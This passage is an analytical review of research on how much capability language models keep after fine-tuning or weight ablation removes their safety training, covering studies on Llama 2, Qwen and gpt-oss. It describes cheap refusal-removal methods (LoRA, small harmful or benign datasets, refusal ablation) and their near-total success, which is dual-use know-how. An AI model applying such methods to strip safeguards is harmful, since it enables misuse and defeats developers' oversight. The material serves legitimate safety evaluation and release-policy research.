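# How much capability a language model loses when fine-tuning removes its safety training

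## What safety training adds and what removing it could damage

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually train them to refuse or deflect harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon or a fraud. This part of a model's training, called safety training, is easy to undo. Since 2023, researchers have shown many times that a modest amount of further training can produce a model that answers almost anything. This report calls that further training safety removal. It may also reduce the model's general ability. Published estimates of this capability loss, which compare the original model with the same model after safety removal, range from no measurable drop to heavy damage.

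### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Knowing grammar, chemistry and programming helps with prediction, so the model learns them too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the process for two models whose weights (the numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. OpenAI pretrained them on trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and filtered out some hazardous material, mainly about biosecurity.

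A pretrained model can continue text but is a poor assistant. Instruction tuning makes it a better one by training it on instructions paired with good responses. Labs now add a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. For gpt-oss, those problems came from coding, mathematics, science and other fields.

Safety training usually comes next. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes the most common procedure, in which human or AI feedback separates unsafe outputs from safe ones and reinforcement learning pushes the model toward the safe ones. Some developers instead train for helpfulness and refusal together, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines moving part of the safety work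 into pretraining.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Safety training usually comes later and changes how the model responds to a request, but mostly not what it is able to say. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* by comparing Meta's original Llama 3 models with versions whose safeguards they had removed, either by fine-tuning or by directly editing the weights. The original models typically answered under 5% of harmful requests, while the share for the stripped versions reached 95%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related biology barely changed, so the models that refused already had the knowledge.

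Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer, which *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats as a separate behaviour. Fine-tuning to remove safety training targets only refusals meant to prevent harm.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, narrower set of examples. It repeatedly compares the model's output with a target and adjusts the weights to make the target more likely.

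Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix of limited rank, which can shift the model's behaviour in only a restricted number of directions. LoRA needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, and people can share the added matrix separately from the model.

Either method can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. This is the main reason to expect any loss of capability. The same weights serve many purposes, so an adjustment that makes refusals less likely may also make the model worse at algebra or clear prose. If the new examples contain no algebra, the training will not correct the damage to it.

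Several kinds of fine-tuning examples weaken refusals. Harmful examples openly show an assistant complying with harmful requests. Identity-shifting examples contain nothing openly harmful but recast the assistant as one that always obeys. Benign examples are training material for an ordinary task, and they can weaken refusals even when no one intends it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, where a developer adapts a model for an innocent purpose and erodes its safeguards as a side effect. Capability loss matters in the accidental case too, because the developer wanted a model that worked better.

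### Three things "capability" can mean

A claim that a model "kept its capabilities" usually rests on one or two tests, and the tests measure different things.

Knowledge is the easiest capability to measure, through accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The standard test is MMLU, which has four-option questions across a wide range of subjects. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) introduced a harder successor with more reasoning questions and ten options, so blind guessing scores 10% instead of 25%. Rewording the prompt also changed scores less, by about 2% on MMLU-Pro compared with 4–5% on MMLU. GPQA is smaller and more difficult. According to the survey *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), it has 448 questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and skilled, motivated non-experts scored 34%.

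WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions stand in for hazardous knowledge but are harmless, so models seldom refuse them and researchers can measure a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues take as the model's answer whichever of the four letters it gives the highest probability, even when its most likely response is a refusal.

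Reasoning means working through a problem to an answer that someone can check. GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, is the usual example. Reasoning is hard to separate from knowledge, but figures from OpenAI give a rough idea of how much each test depends on reasoning. Switching gpt-oss-120b from low to high reasoning effort raised its MMLU score by about 4 points, from 85.9 to 90.0. The gain was 13 points on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA (67.1 to 80.1), and almost 40 on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition (56.3 to 95.8). Part of the difference arises because a score of 86 has less room to rise than a score of 56. Still, these results suggest that a model could lose a fair amount of reasoning ability without much change in its MMLU score.

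Response quality is how good a model's free-form written answers are. There is no answer key, so a human or another model has to judge them. Dombrowski and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku rate answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Multiple-choice tests don't measure response quality, because a model can pick the right letter and still write a vague or rambling paragraph. Sometimes a model can even pick the right letter without recognising the answer, by ruling out weak choices. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, pooled the options of several questions into one long list so that ruling out a few was no longer enough. All eighteen models they tested lost accuracy, and the weakest lost most.

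StrongREJECT works differently from all of these, since it measures answers to harmful requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built it from 313 prompts that the major providers' models reject, plus an automated grader. The grader records whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion:

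score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal makes the first term zero, which makes the whole score zero. An answer with 0.5 for specificity and 0.75 for convincingness scores 0.625. An incoherent answer scores close to zero even though the model complied.

The last case is the reason StrongREJECT exists. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published claim that one jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals) succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, and found that the outputs were mostly vacuous or incoherent. A compliance rate alone can hide that. But StrongREJECT is a weak test of ability, because its designers deliberately chose prompts simple enough for a moderately capable model to answer. A strong model could therefore lose much of its skill on hard problems and still score well.

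### Which model to compare with

The obvious baseline for measuring capability loss is the original safety-trained model. Hossain and colleagues use it to set a utility constraint, which counts a safety removal as successful only if the drop in a benchmark score stays within a set limit. Their limit is a 10% relative drop on MMLU-Pro, so a model that started at 70 could lose seven points, which is not trivial, and still qualify. Other researchers report the drop in absolute points, or the jailbreak tax, which is the fraction of its original accuracy that a model loses when someone bypasses its refusals. Results reported in different measures can't be compared directly.

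The original model is an awkward baseline when the test questions are sensitive. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused them. Any version that answered would appear to have gained ability, even though the main change was that it had stopped refusing.

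A second difficulty is that safety training may itself have reduced the original model's capability. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper on a staged form of safety training, three models scored 0.9 to 3.0 points lower on MMLU after the staged method than after a standard one. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports that teaching safety refusals before "I don't know" refusals substantially reduced general ability, while the reverse order preserved it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found no consistent change across six ability benchmarks when the safety-training answers left out the explicit statement of refusal. These results mostly compare one kind of safety training with another, so they do not show how much capability safety training removes overall, but they make it unsafe to assume that it removes none.

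The alternative baseline is a helpful-only model, which was trained to follow instructions but never to refuse. Suppose this model scores 72 on a test, the safety-trained version scores 70, and the safety-trained version scores 69 after its safety training is removed. The removal lowered the score by one point, which is the capability loss as defined above. The resulting model also scores three points below the helpful-only model, which shows how far it falls short of what the developer could have built without any refusals.

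Helpful-only models are scarce, however. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that when a developer trains for helpfulness and refusal jointly, no version without refusals exists unless the developer makes one separately. The label is also unreliable. OpenAI made its "helpful-only" gpt-oss by further training a model that had already learned to refuse, so it cannot serve as a baseline that never had safety training. Bowen and colleagues also found that Meta described some test models as running "without guardrails" even though they still refused requests. Outside researchers rarely get access to a true helpful-only model and generally have to use the original model.

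### Why developers need the measurement

Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they release them. If removing safety training leaves the model as capable as before, its pre-release capability scores also describe what a malicious user will have, but if the removal does serious damage, those scores overstate the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues found that developers of open-weight models typically test only the safety-trained version. Wallace and colleagues call this the "one key flaw" in such tests when explaining why OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before release. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

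A developer that tests a model with its refusals removed may conclude that the model is safer than it is, because removing the refusals clumsily can damage the model and lower its scores on dangerous tasks. Someone who removed them more carefully could then get more out of the same weights. Unless the developer knows how much ability the removal destroyed, it cannot tell whether low scores reflect that damage or the original model's limits.

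Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service face much the same problem, although they can screen customers' data and withdraw access. Bowen and colleagues cite research in which attackers easily got past such screening, and they noted in March 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the data. They argue that a model with dangerous abilities and strong refusals may be suitable for an ordinary chat service, but that its developer should not release the weights and should offer fine-tuning only with highly reliable safeguards. This argument assumes that the model keeps its dangerous abilities when it loses its refusals.

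Researchers' findings on whether they do survive support three views:

- Safety removal costs almost nothing: Lermen and colleagues, and later Wallace and colleagues, removed refusals and found benchmark scores about where they had been.
- Safety removal has a real cost that common benchmarks miss: Dombrowski and colleagues saw multiple-choice accuracy hold steady while the written answers of fine-tuned models got worse.
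- The cost depends on how the training is done: Hossain and colleagues tried many training configurations on each model and found that some preserved most of its ability while others badly degraded it.

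## The view that removal costs almost nothing

Some researchers hold that removing a model's safety training stops its refusals and leaves nearly everything else in place. They think the resulting model is as capable as the original and answers more requests.

### The first experiments, in 2023

Lermen and colleagues worked with Llama 2-Chat, Meta's family of chat models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The 70B model was the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. Lermen and colleagues undid that training with LoRA on a single GPU for less than $200. They then gave the original and fine-tuned 70B models 783 requests covering seven kinds of misuse. The original refused 744 (95%), and the fine-tuned version refused 5 (0.6%). Software first counted the refusals by looking for stock phrases, and a person then read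 every answer from the fine-tuned model to catch what the software had missed.

They tested the model's ability with MMLU and with HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. MMLU accuracy went from 0.62 to 0.63 and HellaSwag from 0.82 to 0.83. They call overall performance "generally similar". But both tests are multiple choice, so they are weak measures of reasoning or response quality. The paper includes some of the stripped model's answers to harmful requests, but no grades for them.

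Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) conducted a broader study in *Shadow Alignment*. They begin by arguing that a malicious user would have little use for a model that lost its knowledge along with its safety training, because writing malicious software takes programming skill and writing convincing fake news takes some grasp of history and culture. A model fresh from pretraining is no substitute, because it follows instructions poorly.

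They applied full fine-tuning, with only 100 examples, to eight chat models from five organisations, none larger than 13B parameters. They measured compliance on 200 harmful requests and ability on six benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, BBH (23 hard reasoning tasks), TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages), BoolQ (reading comprehension) and PIQA (common sense about the physical world).

| Model | Compliance rate before → after (%) | Average of six benchmarks before → after | Change |
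|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 0.0 → 98.5 | 47.2 → 47.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama 2-13B-Chat | 0.0 → 99.5 | 55.8 → 55.1 | −0.7 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 25.5 → 99.0 | 35.0 → 35.6 | +0.6 |
| InternLM-7B-Chat | 14.0 → 99.0 | 46.2 → 48.8 | +2.6 |
| Baichuan 2-7B-Chat | 18.0 → 98.0 | 49.1 → 48.4 | −0.7 |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 19.0 → 99.5 | 57.1 → 57.5 | +0.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.0 → 99.5 | 49.5 → 48.5 | −1.0 |
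| Vicuna-13B | 8.0 → 98.5 | 55.1 → 55.0 | −0.1 |

Half the average scores rose and half fell, and the largest drop was one point. This is the strongest single set of results from 2023 for the view that removing safety training barely reduces capability.

The averages hide some large swings. Baichuan 2-7B lost 6.3 points on PIQA and 4.7 on TyDiQA but gained 7.9 on BBH, so its average barely changed. Falcon lost 6.4 points on BBH and gained 4.3 on PIQA. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gains appeared because safety training had reduced the original models' abilities and undoing it restored some of what was lost. That may be right, but the gains could also be noise. If they are real, losses of the same size in the same model probably are too.

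The drops are most consistent in arithmetic. Both Llama models, both Baichuan models, InternLM and the smaller Vicuna scored 0.4 to 3.0 points lower on GSM8K after fine-tuning. The smaller Vicuna fell from 23.7 to 21.3, a loss of about a tenth. Five of these six models also scored lower on TyDiQA and five on MMLU, although none of the MMLU drops was larger than half a point. Falcon's results on MMLU and GSM8K are weak evidence either way because its scores had little room to fall. It scored 26.0 on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25, and solved under 4% of the GSM8K problems.

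Yang and colleagues also checked written answers, which Lermen and colleagues did not. They gave the original and stripped models 780 ordinary prompts from four collections. GPT-4 and a model trained to predict human preferences each rated the answers. GPT-4 agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time on one of the collections. Neither set of ratings showed an obvious difference between the original and stripped models. But when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-13B on larger numbers of harmful examples, its score fell on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model gives truthful answers. Their claim that removing safety training barely reduces capability therefore applies to a small amount of fine-tuning.

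### OpenAI's result for gpt-oss

By 2025 open-weight models were far stronger, and OpenAI ran a similar experiment before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, further reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%. They report that this approach "can maintain model capabilities on benchmarks such as GPQA".

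GPQA is much harder than any test in the 2023 papers, so an unchanged score would strongly support this view. But the claim rests on that one sentence, which also includes the condition that the training needed "mild hyperparameter tuning" (some adjustment of its settings). This implies that some settings would have done worse. Neither the main text nor the appendices give GPQA scores before and after the training. OpenAI's model card lists 80.1 on GPQA Diamond for the released model but has no matching score for the version without refusals.

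The biology tests fill part of the gap, because Wallace and colleagues compare the original model with a version trained only to stop refusing. On multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, the score went from 68.0 to 67.0. On TroubleshootingBench, where the model must work out what went wrong in an unpublished laboratory procedure, it went from 23.0 to 23.7. On ProtocolQA, a similar test built on published procedures, the score fell further, from 26.5 to 22.5. Refusals can't explain the drop, since OpenAI checked that the model never refused on that test. But ProtocolQA has only 108 questions, so four points is about four questions, and a change that small may not be detectable.

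Outsiders reviewed the method but did not check the GPQA claim. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's plans before the release. It asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning and to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. METR later counted this request as met, noting that several of the published graphs include the version fine-tuned only to remove refusals. The review was deliberately narrow and did not assess the model's overall capabilities. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text, but it reports that this process did not change its conclusions.

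OpenAI's practice also suggests it believes that this kind of training does little damage to a model's capabilities. It calls the training highly effective and has used it to make helpful-only versions of other models, including ChatGPT agent. If the training did serious damage, OpenAI would be underestimating the risks of its own products.

### The argument from unchanged scores

Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

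1. Refusal is separate from knowledge. A model learns what it knows mostly in pretraining, and safety training adds a tendency to decline certain requests.
2. The update is small. Removing that tendency takes very little training compared with what went into the model.
3. The scores do not move. Benchmarks give about the same result before and after.

From these, holders conclude that a stripped model keeps practically all of its ability.

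Unchanged scores alone support only the claim that the model kept the abilities those benchmarks test. To conclude that it kept its abilities in general, people who hold this view also need the premises that refusal is separate from knowledge and that the update is small. If both are true, there is little reason to expect damage to abilities the benchmarks don't cover. It therefore matters whether anyone has tested those premises or only assumed them.

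All three studies test whether scores change, but not equally well. Lermen and colleagues use two benchmarks and report full results for one model. Yang and colleagues use six benchmarks and eight models, and also check written answers. Wallace and colleagues give a few biology scores and one sentence about GPQA.

The claim that refusal is separate from knowledge combines two claims. The first is that a model that refuses a question may still have the knowledge to answer it. There is decent evidence for this. Dombrowski and colleagues found that accuracy on related multiple-choice questions hardly changes after the refusals are removed. Yang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on 200 requests from three categories of harm that were absent from the fine-tuning examples, and the models answered nearly all of them. The examples were entirely in English, yet the fine-tuned Llama 2-13B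 complied with 98.5% of the requests in Chinese and 92.5% in French. A hundred English examples about other subjects could not have taught it what to say, so any substance in the answers must have come from earlier training. Human annotators rated 76% of that model's answers to the English requests as extremely harmful, which suggests the answers had some substance, though an answer can be extremely harmful in tone and still get its facts wrong.

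Wallace and colleagues report that removing gpt-oss's refusals alone raised its score from 0.0 to 62.5 on long-form biology questions that the original model had refused. The model evidently had most of this knowledge already, since training that rewarded compliance is unlikely to have taught it that much biology.

The other claim is that training can remove the refusals without affecting the knowledge. This claim is stronger, because a model could know an answer it refuses to give and still lose some of its knowledge when someone changes the weights behind the refusal. None of the three studies tests this by looking inside a model. Lermen and colleagues assume it. Yang and colleagues draw on *LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, which found that 1,000 examples were enough to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. But as Yang and colleagues describe it, *LIMA* assumes that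 the model already has the knowledge and that the later training only triggers it. That is a reasonable guess, and it is consistent with unchanged benchmark scores, but the scores could also stay the same if the model had lost something the benchmarks don't measure.

"The update is small" means something different in each study. For Lermen and colleagues it refers to the number of weights in training. Suppose a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a second term:

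output = Wx + BAx

Training changes only A and B. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. At rank 10, A and B together contain 20,000, or 2% as many. This restricts the directions in which the model's behaviour can shift, but not how far, because the numbers in A and B can grow large.

Yang and colleagues used only 100 examples, compared with roughly 100,000 in the safety training of the Llama 2 models, though they used full fine-tuning, so every weight could change. Wallace and colleagues call their training "incremental", which is a fair description for a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. But none of the three papers reports how far the weights moved.

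The small size of the update also gives this view less independent support than it seems to. In Lermen and colleagues' experiment, the same small update that left MMLU scores unchanged cut refusals from 95% to under 1%, so a small update can have a very large effect on behaviour. The view depends on the update's effects being narrow, and the evidence for that is again the benchmark scores.

### Why holders want release decisions to assume full strength

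On this view, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should judge the model as if it had no refusals and all of its ability. Lermen and colleagues argue that safety training does not effectively prevent misuse once the weights are public. Fine-tuning costs orders of magnitude less than building a model, so many people who could never afford to train Llama 2 can afford to remove its safety training. Lermen and colleagues don't oppose every release, and they acknowledge that open weights make some kinds of research possible, but they ask developers to evaluate the risks of fine-tuning before releasing weights.

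The forum essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* is blunter, describing guardrails as offering "little to no defense in the case of open models", partly because many developers of open models include few to begin with. Casper and colleagues emphasise that people can modify open-weight models however they like, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. The stakes have also risen since 2023, because open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

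The assumption that a model keeps its full capability after removal appeals even to people who doubt that the loss is exactly zero, because a published model can't be recalled. A developer who wrongly assumes full capability overestimates the danger and may hold back a useful model for some months. People who hold this view think it is far worse to wrongly count on removal damaging the model, because the developer would then have published a dangerous one.

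OpenAI assumed that gpt-oss would keep its full strength once its refusals were removed, and released it anyway. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. After removing the refusals, they also trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity. This raises capability, which is a separate matter from how much capability is lost by removing refusals. They then compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models that anyone could already download. The fine-tuned gpt-oss fell below o3 overall, and o3 was under the level that OpenAI calls "High", at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI judged the added risk to be small without relying on refusals, and holders of this view think that is the right way to judge it.

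If refusals offer no real protection, a developer who wants to publish a safer model has to make it less capable of harm. Lermen and colleagues mention filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, but they doubt this helps when the same knowledge also has harmless uses. They knew of no technique that could provably remove unsafe capabilities without compromising the model. OpenAI's experience with filtering was not encouraging either. Its gpt-oss model had about half as much biology-related pretraining data as o4-mini, which has similar general ability, but the two scored about the same on biology after Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both.

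The assumption needs to be more accurate when a model is close to the danger threshold. A four-point loss, like the one on ProtocolQA, would not change the decision for a model far above or below the threshold. For a model just above it, the same loss could determine whether the stripped version counts as dangerous, so the developer would need a much better measurement than any of these three studies provides.

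## The view that removal has a cost that common benchmarks miss

Other researchers agree that removing a model's refusals barely changes its benchmark scores, but they think the scores miss some of the damage. Most of the scores come from multiple-choice tests, which don't measure the quality of written responses, while people who ask a model for help usually want a few paragraphs of explanation. Fine-tuning could plausibly make those responses worse, because its examples are written answers that directly affect how the model writes.

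The main evidence comes from Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, who developed the Safety Gap Toolkit. They tested the same models on knowledge and writing, and the two tests gave different results.

### What the toolkit measured

The toolkit is software that removes a model's refusals and then tests the model in three ways. It measures hazardous knowledge with WMDP, and response quality by having Claude 3.5 Haiku rate 100 trivia answers. It also uses StrongREJECT's grader to measure how often the model complies with 1,111 harmful requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Dombrowski and colleagues produced these requests because existing collections mostly cover ordinary crime.

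Dombrowski and colleagues tested six Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion. They made three versions of each by fine-tuning it separately on 51 harmful examples, 50 benign examples and 1,000 benign examples. They also tried refusal ablation, which edits the weights directly, without training. Ablation failed on the smallest Qwen model, and they did not get a good ablated version of the largest Llama.

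The table compares the original model's accuracy and compliance in biology with those of the version trained on harmful examples. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Compliance before → after | Quality: original | Quality: harmful examples | Quality: benign examples (50 / 1,000) | Quality: refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 57 → 57 | 2 → 58 | 80 | 58 | 65 / 73 | 81 |
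| Llama 3.2-3B | 66 → 67 | 3 → 70 | 89 | 74 | 73 / 76 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 73 → 73 | 0 → 73 | 93 | 70 | 83 / 81 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 83 → 82 | 39 → 81 | 96 | 85 | 85 / 88 | 95 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 82 → 82 | 18 → 78 | 97 | 84 | 87 / 90 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 85 → 85 | 3 → 80 | 97 | 92 | 91 / 89 | – |
| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | 51 → 45 | 74 → 51 | 69 | 55 | 56 / 57 | – |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 67 → 67 | 75 → 79 | 87 | 69 | 68 / 71 | 82 |
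| Qwen 2.5-7B | 75 → 75 | 43 → 98 | 93 | 88 | 87 / 77 | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 81 → 82 | 20 → 95 | 95 | 88 | 83 / 84 | 94 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 84 → 84 | 21 → 92 | 97 | 89 | 86 / 84 | 97 |

Accuracy barely changed after training on harmful examples. Apart from the smallest Qwen, no model's score changed by more than two points in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. However, cybersecurity scores fell in eight of the eleven models and rose in none.

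Compliance rose sharply in most models, but the usual summary (from under 5% to as much as 95%) doesn't fit all of them. All the Llama models except the two 70B ones started below 5%, four of six in total, while every Qwen model already answered at least a fifth of the biology requests. Training on harmful examples brought the Llama models to between 58% and 81%. Rates of 95% or more came from refusal ablation and from some of the larger Qwen models.

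Response quality fell in every case. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a typical drop of 10 to 30 percentage points for Llama, but their table shows drops of 5 to 23. Larger models lost less. Among the Llama models trained on harmful examples, the three smallest lost 15 to 23 points, the two 70B models lost 11 and 13, and the 405B model lost 5. The two smallest Qwen models lost 14 and 18 points, and the other three lost 5 to 8.

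These results are the main evidence for this view. All 33 fine-tuned versions got a lower quality rating than the model they came from. A researcher who ran only WMDP on the versions trained on harmful examples would have concluded that nearly all of them were as good as before. Lermen and colleagues were in a similar position in 2023.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council report a stranger example of the same split in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks, including school science questions answered with a single letter. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters improved on these questions from 78% to 87%. But models trained this way learned to reply in single letters even to open-ended questions from safety tests. An automated safety judge labelled many of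 these replies unsafe, which made the problem harder to see. Vishnubhotla and colleagues concluded that the judge mistook a lack of capability for a lack of safety.

This result shows that multiple-choice accuracy can rise while a model becomes useless for writing. The training was harmless and used an unusually restrictive answer format, so the result doesn't establish that removing refusals makes a model incoherent. Compliance rates may also mislead, since a judge may count a broken answer as a harmful one.

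### How much 100 questions can show

A quality score based on 100 questions is fairly imprecise. If the judge simply marked each answer good or bad, a true score of p would have a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / 100)

At p = 0.5 the standard error is 0.05, or 5 points, so the 95% margin is about 10 points either way. The margin shrinks near the top of the scale, to a little over 3 points at 97%, where the largest models start.

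A drop is the difference between two scores, so its margin of error reflects the error in both. Llama 3.1-8B dropped 23 points with a margin of about 10, which is hard to attribute to chance. Llama 3.1-405B dropped 5 points with a margin of about 6, so that result on its own could be chance. By the same calculation, eight of the eleven drops after training on harmful examples are larger than their margins. The exceptions are Llama 3.1-405B and the 7B and 32B Qwen models.

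These margins are probably too wide, because the original and fine-tuned versions answered the same questions, so some of the luck cancels out. Chance alone is also unlikely to have lowered all eleven scores, since a fair coin lands tails eleven times in a row only about once in 2,000 tries. We can therefore be fairly confident that there is a drop, but not about its size in any one model.

The margins of error also account only for random variation in the choice of questions. The paper lists one fine-tuned model for each combination of original model and training set, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training. All the ratings come from a single judge, so adding more questions would not correct any bias in that judge.

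### Losing refusals or fine-tuning on a small set

The quality drop might have nothing to do with safety. Training on a small, narrow set of examples could make a model write worse whatever the examples are about. The toolkit's results with benign examples support this explanation. Averaged over the eleven models, quality fell by 13 points after training on harmful examples, 12 after the small benign set and 11 after the large one. In the three largest Qwen models, both benign sets lowered quality more than the harmful examples did.

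The largest losses of knowledge in the bigger models also came from benign data. After training on 1,000 benign examples, the 72B Qwen model fell from 63% to 54% on the cybersecurity questions, and the 32B model fell from 61% to 53%. Neither model lost more than one percentage point on those questions after training on harmful examples.

However, the benign examples weakened refusals too. After fine-tuning on the larger benign set, Llama 3.1-8B went from answering none of the harmful biology requests to answering 86% of them, even though many of the examples showed an assistant refusing. Both kinds of fine-tuning therefore combined narrow training with a loss of safety, and comparing them can't show which of these factors lowered the quality.

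Refusal ablation removes refusals without any training, so it separates the effect of losing refusals from the effect of training. A model can evidently stop refusing and still write about as well as before. The ablated models answered between 67% and 100% of the biology requests, and in eight of nine cases their quality ratings stayed within two points of the original model's. The exception, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, lost five points.

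The smallest Qwen model, by contrast, answered about three quarters of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, so it had few refusals to lose. It answered fewer after each round of fine-tuning, and its quality still fell by 12 to 14 points. Lost refusals can hardly explain this drop, though the lower compliance may itself result from worse writing.

These results suggest that the fine-tuning is the main cause. Evidence from publicly released models fits this explanation. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen with the models they came from, and reports an average loss in general ability of 9.5 points for Llama and 9.2 for Qwen. The collection includes some versions made to remove refusals, but the large losses often occurred in versions made for coding.

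People who hold this view can accept all of that, because a model that lost its refusals through fine-tuning still writes worse than the original, whatever the reason. But the reason matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the damage protects against misuse only if nobody can avoid it. The ablated models suggest that it can be avoided.

### Lost ability or a changed style

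A lower rating could mean that the model has become less able, or only that it now writes in a way the judge dislikes. The toolkit's quality test is poorly suited to telling these apart. The trivia questions come with known answers, but Dombrowski and colleagues used only the questions and asked the judge to rate the quality of the model's responses. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, describes the rating as "independent of truthfulness or appropriateness". A fluent wrong answer could therefore score higher than a curt correct one.

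The training data give some reason to suspect a change in style. The few answers the paper prints from the harmful examples are short and chatty, and a model that picked up this style might give less detailed answers to trivia questions. The benign answers come from a public collection, and models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote them, according to the 2024 paper that introduced the collection. A 72B model that learns to imitate these answers may write like a much smaller model without losing any knowledge.

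Whether a shorter answer would lose marks depends on the judge. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier findings that GPT-4 tends to prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on 50 pairs of answers, where one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts. Three judges preferred the longer version, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. The Claude judge slightly preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on one common test, with every score below 0.011, but cautions that the result may not hold for other tasks.

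The toolkit used a Claude judge, so a preference for length is probably not the main explanation. That explanation is still possible, because both of these tests had judges compare pairs of answers, whereas the toolkit reports a separate rating for each model. A judge might also penalise other features of style, such as an abrupt or overly casual tone.

A change of style can't explain all the losses. The two large Qwen models lost 8 and 9 points on cybersecurity questions after training on the larger benign set, and those questions required no writing. But after training on harmful examples, knowledge held steady and only the quality rating fell, as a change of style would produce.

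Yang and colleagues' 2023 ratings of written answers are also evidence against a large loss. They showed no obvious difference after removal, on almost eight times as many prompts as the toolkit used. Yang and colleagues tested only small models, where Dombrowski and colleagues found the biggest drops, so model size doesn't explain the disagreement. The judges, prompts, training examples and type of fine-tuning also differed, and any of these could explain it. Marking the toolkit's trivia answers against the known correct ones would be an easy way to learn whether the fine-tuned models had become less accurate or had only changed how they answered.

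### Combining knowledge and compliance in one number

A model is dangerous to the extent that it both knows harmful things and is willing to explain them. Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two by multiplication:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

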